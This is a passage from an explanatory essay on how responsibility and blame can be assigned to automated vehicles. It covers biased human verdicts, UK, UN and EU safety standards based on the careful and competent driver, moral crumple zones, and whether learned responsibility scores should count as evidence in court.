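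Human moral rules also may not apply unchanged to a machine. Kauppinen thinks a driver might be allowed to protect their own life in some emergencies where a programmer, who isn't in danger, shouldn't make the car favour its user. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* argues that there must be some constraint against self-driving cars doing harm, but that its precise form isn't settled.

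A forward-looking duty doesn't fully close the responsibility gap either, because someone still has to answer for the car's failures. *Blaming the autonomous vehicle computer as a regulatory strategy* (2022) criticises the industry for seeking state laws that treat the computer as the driver, which can leave no person at fault.

### Who decides which verdicts are biased?

Engineers who still want to learn from human verdicts could first try to correct those verdicts. Kauppinen would see less need for this. He points out that we get angry at a cyclist who assumes we will give way but not at one who just didn't notice us, and he sees no reason to think such everyday verdicts are systematically mistaken. The experiments on outcomes, motives and wording give some reason to doubt this, although they mostly measure how much people blame someone after a crash, not how well they recognise recklessness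 as it happens.

Subtracting the average effect of a known bias would be a simple correction, but that average changes with the situation. In the Cardiff experiments, a collision added 1.8 points when crossing the line was legal. Subtracting that amount would leave 0.8 points of the effect when crossing was illegal. The correction could also remove too much, since a crash can be real evidence of poor driving.

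Even when engineers agree that two scores should be equal, the data doesn't show what that score should be. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, Awad and colleagues' participants gave a human main driver 78 points and a machine main driver 57. If that difference is a bias, the engineer could raise the machine's score to 78, lower the human's to 57, or set both to the same number in between. A manufacturer would have a reason to prefer the lower score.

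People who blame a machine more than a human driver for the same manoeuvre may be prejudiced against machines, or they may reasonably expect more from a company that could have tested its software first. To choose between these explanations, an engineer needs a view about how automated cars should treat other road users, which is what people's judgments of blame were supposed to provide.

Official findings of fault can also be biased. Koopman points out that robotaxi companies hold the crash data, can pay for lawyers, and can settle cases without admitting blame, while a moderately injured pedestrian may struggle to get legal help. Two of one company's robotaxis hit the same vehicle behind a tow truck. The company blamed the "improperly" positioned vehicle, but later recalled its software to fix the problem. Koopman wants transparent, independent review of how companies assign blame, but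 says no routine system for this exists, and someone would have to find a way to fund one without creating a new bias.

The people who gave the verdicts could help correct them. Researchers could show them two clips of identical driving, one ending in a crash and the other in a near miss, and ask whether they still want to score the two differently. If they change their minds, the difference was a mistake by their own standards, and the engineer has a good reason to remove it. Researchers could also show them a human and a machine doing the same thing. If they still expect more of the machine, the engineer would need a better reason to overrule them than a preference for equal scores. This wouldn't resolve disagreements between people who have thought about the same clips and still give different verdicts.

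## Whose standard should count, and who answers for it?

When people still disagree about a clip after careful thought, an engineer fitting a metric to "human judgment" has to decide whose judgment to use.

### Whose verdicts?

Some of the disagreement is between individuals. The formula that best predicted the average ratings of Jane's late commute was the best model for only 3 of the 50 participants. Judgments also differ between countries. In the Moral Machine, an online game, people chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions tended to be less willing to spare pedestrians who were crossing illegally. A planner that discounts the risk to whoever is responsible would need to discount it more in those countries to match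 local opinion. But the players were volunteers, and they were choosing victims rather than judging a crash.

Some judgments vary less between countries. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, using stories in which a vehicle injured a pedestrian. Participants held someone riding in a driverless car more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although neither could control the vehicle. The result was the same in China and South Korea, but these are only two countries, and people can agree on who is more responsible while disagreeing on how much.

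How people usually travel may also matter, because a custom of not stopping at crossings benefits drivers but not pedestrians. Recordings hide part of the disagreement, because a pedestrian who wanted to cross but gave up looks the same as one who was happy to wait.

Averaging everyone's verdicts still requires a choice about whose standard counts. Suppose 100 people watch a driver fail to stop at a crossing. Eighty of them mostly drive and rate the driver's blame at 40 points, while the 20 who mostly walk rate it at 80. The average is 48 if every person has equal weight and 60 if the two groups do, and an engineer can't tell from the ratings which weighting is right.

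Following local norms makes a car safer because nearby road users can predict it more easily. But these norms can vary widely from one junction to the next, as yielding rates did in Milwaukee, and they can favour whoever is already in the stronger position. A public standard at least lets people who rarely appear in the recordings help choose it, and gives them someone to complain to if it is bad. However, a standard that covers a whole country will be vague, because it can't describe every ramp. A sensible compromise is for the public standard to set the minimum and for local custom to settle what the standard leaves open, such as whether cars at a particular ramp take turns.

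### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and must aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the act until both Houses of Parliament approve the principles.

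The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The principles are still a draft, which the government published in June 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

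The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the safety standard as equivalent to that of a careful and competent driver, not higher. The department argues that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a stricter one could delay cars that would make the roads safer. It also considers a careful and competent driver better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

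The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered two alternatives: requiring cars to be safer than the average human driver, or requiring them to be as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault. The second would have made responsibility metrics central to approval, because officials would have needed a way to decide fault. Officials might also have approved Koopman's robotaxi under that standard, even though other drivers keep hitting it from behind.

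The department found no clear definition of careful and competent driving, so the draft describes it through behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably, and being considerate around people such as pedestrians and cyclists. In six workshops, members of the public also tended to describe good driving by what drivers do rather than by statistics or outcomes, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

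Two of the British principles are directly relevant to a responsibility metric. Principle 6 is meant to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a metric that shifts danger from drivers to cyclists would be hard to defend even if total harm fell. Principle 10 covers cases where officials judge a car's safety by comparing it with human drivers or by using data derived from them. The data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following traffic rules.

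A filter like this would discard the 304 drivers in the Milwaukee observations who didn't yield and keep the 60 who did. A metric trained on those 60 would learn a strong duty to stop, but that duty would come from the traffic law used to filter the recordings, so learning would add little. At a merge where the law allows either order, the filter would keep both considerate and pushy drivers. If A and B are both careful and competent, A would wait for a suitable gap and B might well make one, but the principles don't settle how to divide the effort between them.

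### The competent driver in UN rules

Regulation 157 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, comes much closer to a numerical standard. The car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, whoever is at fault.

One rule fits the merge almost exactly. Suppose B is automated, and A moves in front at a lower speed and holds that speed. B must avoid a collision if:

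time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The time to collision is the gap divided by v, and is measured in seconds from the moment A's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. In effect, B is expected to start braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds.

If B is travelling at 30 metres per second and A at 20, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The table compares this with a human driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², as in the earlier examples, and who needs about 22.5 metres:

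| Gap when A crosses the line | Could the human driver avoid the crash? | Must the automated B avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Yes | Yes |
| 20 m | No | Yes |
| 10 m | No | Not under this formula |

At 20 metres, B fails the UN test even though this human driver would also have hit A. B's right of way makes no difference. The duty applies only if A's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, a condition that roughly accounts for the information B could have had.

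The rule determines only whether the automated car did its part. Even if A cut in recklessly, the regulation has no formula for A's share of the responsibility. For situations without a specific rule, the 2021 text, as reproduced by Lexploria, applies the standard of what "a competent and careful human driver" could have done to minimise the risk. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two driver models that separate preventable from unpreventable crashes in three types of motorway event.

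Regulation 157 also allows for local differences. Above 60 km/h, national rules set the minimum following distance. The car may leave its lane to clear a path for an ambulance if national rules or "common practise by other road users" require it, so custom can create a duty even where the law doesn't.

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for systems that do all of the driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among the supporters. The rules aren't yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, Regulation 185 will count as adopted after six months, likely in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

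The new regulation requires automated systems, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the Department for Transport. Manufacturers have to support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and keep monitoring their cars on the road. But proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would give them a good deal of freedom in defining the driver. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept and allows for national differences. It could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and no approach would be presumed better. The choice could affect many cases, since the three reference drivers that Xiao and colleagues tried gave conflicting results for about 24% of their city crashes.

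The rules also bar automated driving systems from relying on self-modifying systems that learn in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company could still learn an allocation of responsibility from recordings, test it and then keep it unchanged in the software. A car that spent a week in a new city and then revised its own model of who should yield would probably break the rule. Updating its estimate of whether one driver is aggressive probably wouldn't, because the model stays the same.

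### European and German principles

The EU's approval rules began with a weaker comparison. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. It doesn't require the driver of that vehicle to be careful or competent. Because the rule compares overall risk, a large gain for passengers could offset a loss for cyclists. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that neither this text nor Regulation 157 defines "safety" or "risk". They warn that people can agree that cars should be safe while meaning different things by "safe".

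The EU expert group's non-binding 2020 report goes further on responsibility. AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020) describes its twenty recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility, which are meant for manufacturers and policymakers to act on. The report treats explaining a car's behaviour, deciding who is culpable and compensating victims as separate tasks. A responsibility metric might help explain a car's behaviour without being fit for deciding who is culpable. The recommendations don't specify how a planner should score anyone's responsibility.

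Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. In an unavoidable accident, a car may not choose whom to hit by age, sex or other personal features. Programming it to reduce the number of injuries can be acceptable, but people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who weren't. This last rule would protect Kauppinen's Sven on the footpath. It helps less at the merge, where A and B both add to the risk just by driving, because it includes no way to measure how involved each person is. A metric could provide one, but its designers would then be deciding whom the rule protects.

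The German rules also shift accountability from the person in the driving seat to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law.

### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

Suppose automated car A merges because its learned allocation assigned most of the effort of avoiding a collision to car B. B doesn't brake, and the cars collide. The engineer who wrote the training loss never decided that B should yield at that ramp. The drivers in the recordings didn't know their driving would be used to set anyone's duty, and A's passenger was reading. Each of them can truthfully deny having made the decision, which leaves a responsibility gap.

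The gap is widest for personal guilt. It is much easier to make a company pay compensation, explain what happened and fix the software, because none of this requires finding one person with a guilty mind. Britain's Department for Transport says that when nobody on board is in charge of a car, the company operating it will have general responsibility for problems during the journey. Criminal law is harder to adapt. *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* asks whether designing cars to obey the law is enough or whether new criminal laws are needed, and notes that some jurisdictions have already legislated on criminal liability when humans and robots interact.

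People can also close the gap by blaming the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a system's failure can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside; in a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

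In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the test driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but didn't charge Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But federal investigators also found that Uber hadn't designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they criticised the company's supervision of its test drivers.

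The experiments by Zhai and colleagues suggest that even passengers can end up in this position. Participants held people in driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers because they expected them to foresee what using such a car might lead to. They didn't think the people in driverless cars had more control. The result held even when the owner or passenger wasn't in the car.

A responsibility metric can also create a moral crumple zone, and the human who takes the blame may be in the other car. Under Niu and colleagues' method, if automated car A cuts in front of human driver B and leaves just enough room to brake, B gets all the responsibility for not braking. A company that reported this score would shift the blame for its own car's manoeuvre onto someone who had perhaps a second to respond. Investigators can guard against this by scoring the whole encounter, including the decision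 to cut in, and by checking whether an ordinary person could have reacted in the time left.

Regulation 157 requires each car to record when the system asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it detects a collision. This should make it harder to blame a driver for something the software did. However, the timestamps need only be accurate to within a second. If the log shows a driver taking control one second before a crash, the true interval could be anything from zero to three seconds, because both times could be off. The draft British principles don't cover these handovers, which the government plans to deal with elsewhere in its rules.

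### Answering for the metric itself

Nobody decided what B should do at that particular ramp, but people at the company chose which recordings to use, what to assume drivers wanted, and how heavily to penalise a duty that recorded drivers failed to meet. Those choices produced the answer. In Cosner and colleagues' method, two weights set the duty at roughly the level that 99% of drivers reach. If a company changed the weights so that only 90% reached it, the company would be expecting more of B, and it should be able to name the person who approved the change and explain why.

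*When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) adopts a demanding definition of accountability. The system must be able to explain its decisions through the mechanism that actually produced them, and its designers must have openly elicited the values behind it, with all stakeholders involved. A learned allocation fails the second condition if the company only recorded how people drive. A's passenger at least chose the service, but B never agreed to anything and may not know that the other car is automated.

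Merging makes the first condition hard to meet. Di and colleagues suggest judging manoeuvres like parking by whether the car follows set rules, but judging merging by its results, because it is hard to specify in advance. They acknowledge that decisions learned from results are harder to interpret. Merging, where engineers most want a learned division of responsibility, is therefore one of the hardest manoeuvres to explain.

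Regulators haven't settled how much explanation to require. The British draft leaves out explainability on the grounds that other parts of the framework can deal with it better. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns at the UN about systems in which a single AI model does all the driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's paper lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. A γ that the planner actually uses would give investigators something to inspect, which is one reason to prefer explicit responsibility models to learning from preferences alone.

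Responsibility can also become unclear when more than one company is involved. Another October paper, from the UK and its vehicle certification agency, considers approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into. It lists unclear legal responsibility and suppliers withholding information as possible problems. If one company trains the allocation and another sells the car, the seller may be unable to explain why A expected B to brake. The simplest remedy is to make one company answer to the public for the whole car and let it recover its losses from the supplier by contract.

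### Should the score count in court?

Suppose B's driver sues, and the company tells the court that its metric assigns B 80% of the responsibility. Nobody can check that figure the way a technician checks a speed camera, by driving past it at a known speed. No merge has a known true share of responsibility to test the metric against, so the metric has no error rate in the usual sense.

If the company learned from recordings that most drivers at such ramps make room, the score shows that B did something unusual, not that B broke a duty. The law may have given B the right of way. Blaming B would also be circular, because the company would be judging B by the same expectation it had used to plan the merge.

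The underlying recording is better evidence than a responsibility score because both sides can examine it and dispute what it means. A replay with a competent driver is also better evidence, as long as the expert shows what happens under several reasonable assumptions about reaction time and braking. A court could admit a responsibility score on similar terms. The company would have to disclose the training data and settings, let B's experts run the model, and report how much the score changes when the expected behaviour changes. If B's share falls from 80% to 20% once the model assumes that A should have waited, the court will learn more from that change than from either number.

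Current records may not be enough for this. The log that Regulation 157 requires identifies the software version and lists events such as the start of a lane change, but it doesn't have to include the car's predictions or any value of γ. Investigators would need the company to preserve those too, along with the model as it was at the time.

With such records, the score could be more useful as evidence about the company than about B. It would show what A's software relied on B to do when A pulled out. If the company's data showed that one driver in ten at that ramp wouldn't brake, and its planner merged anyway, that would bear directly on whether the company took reasonable care.
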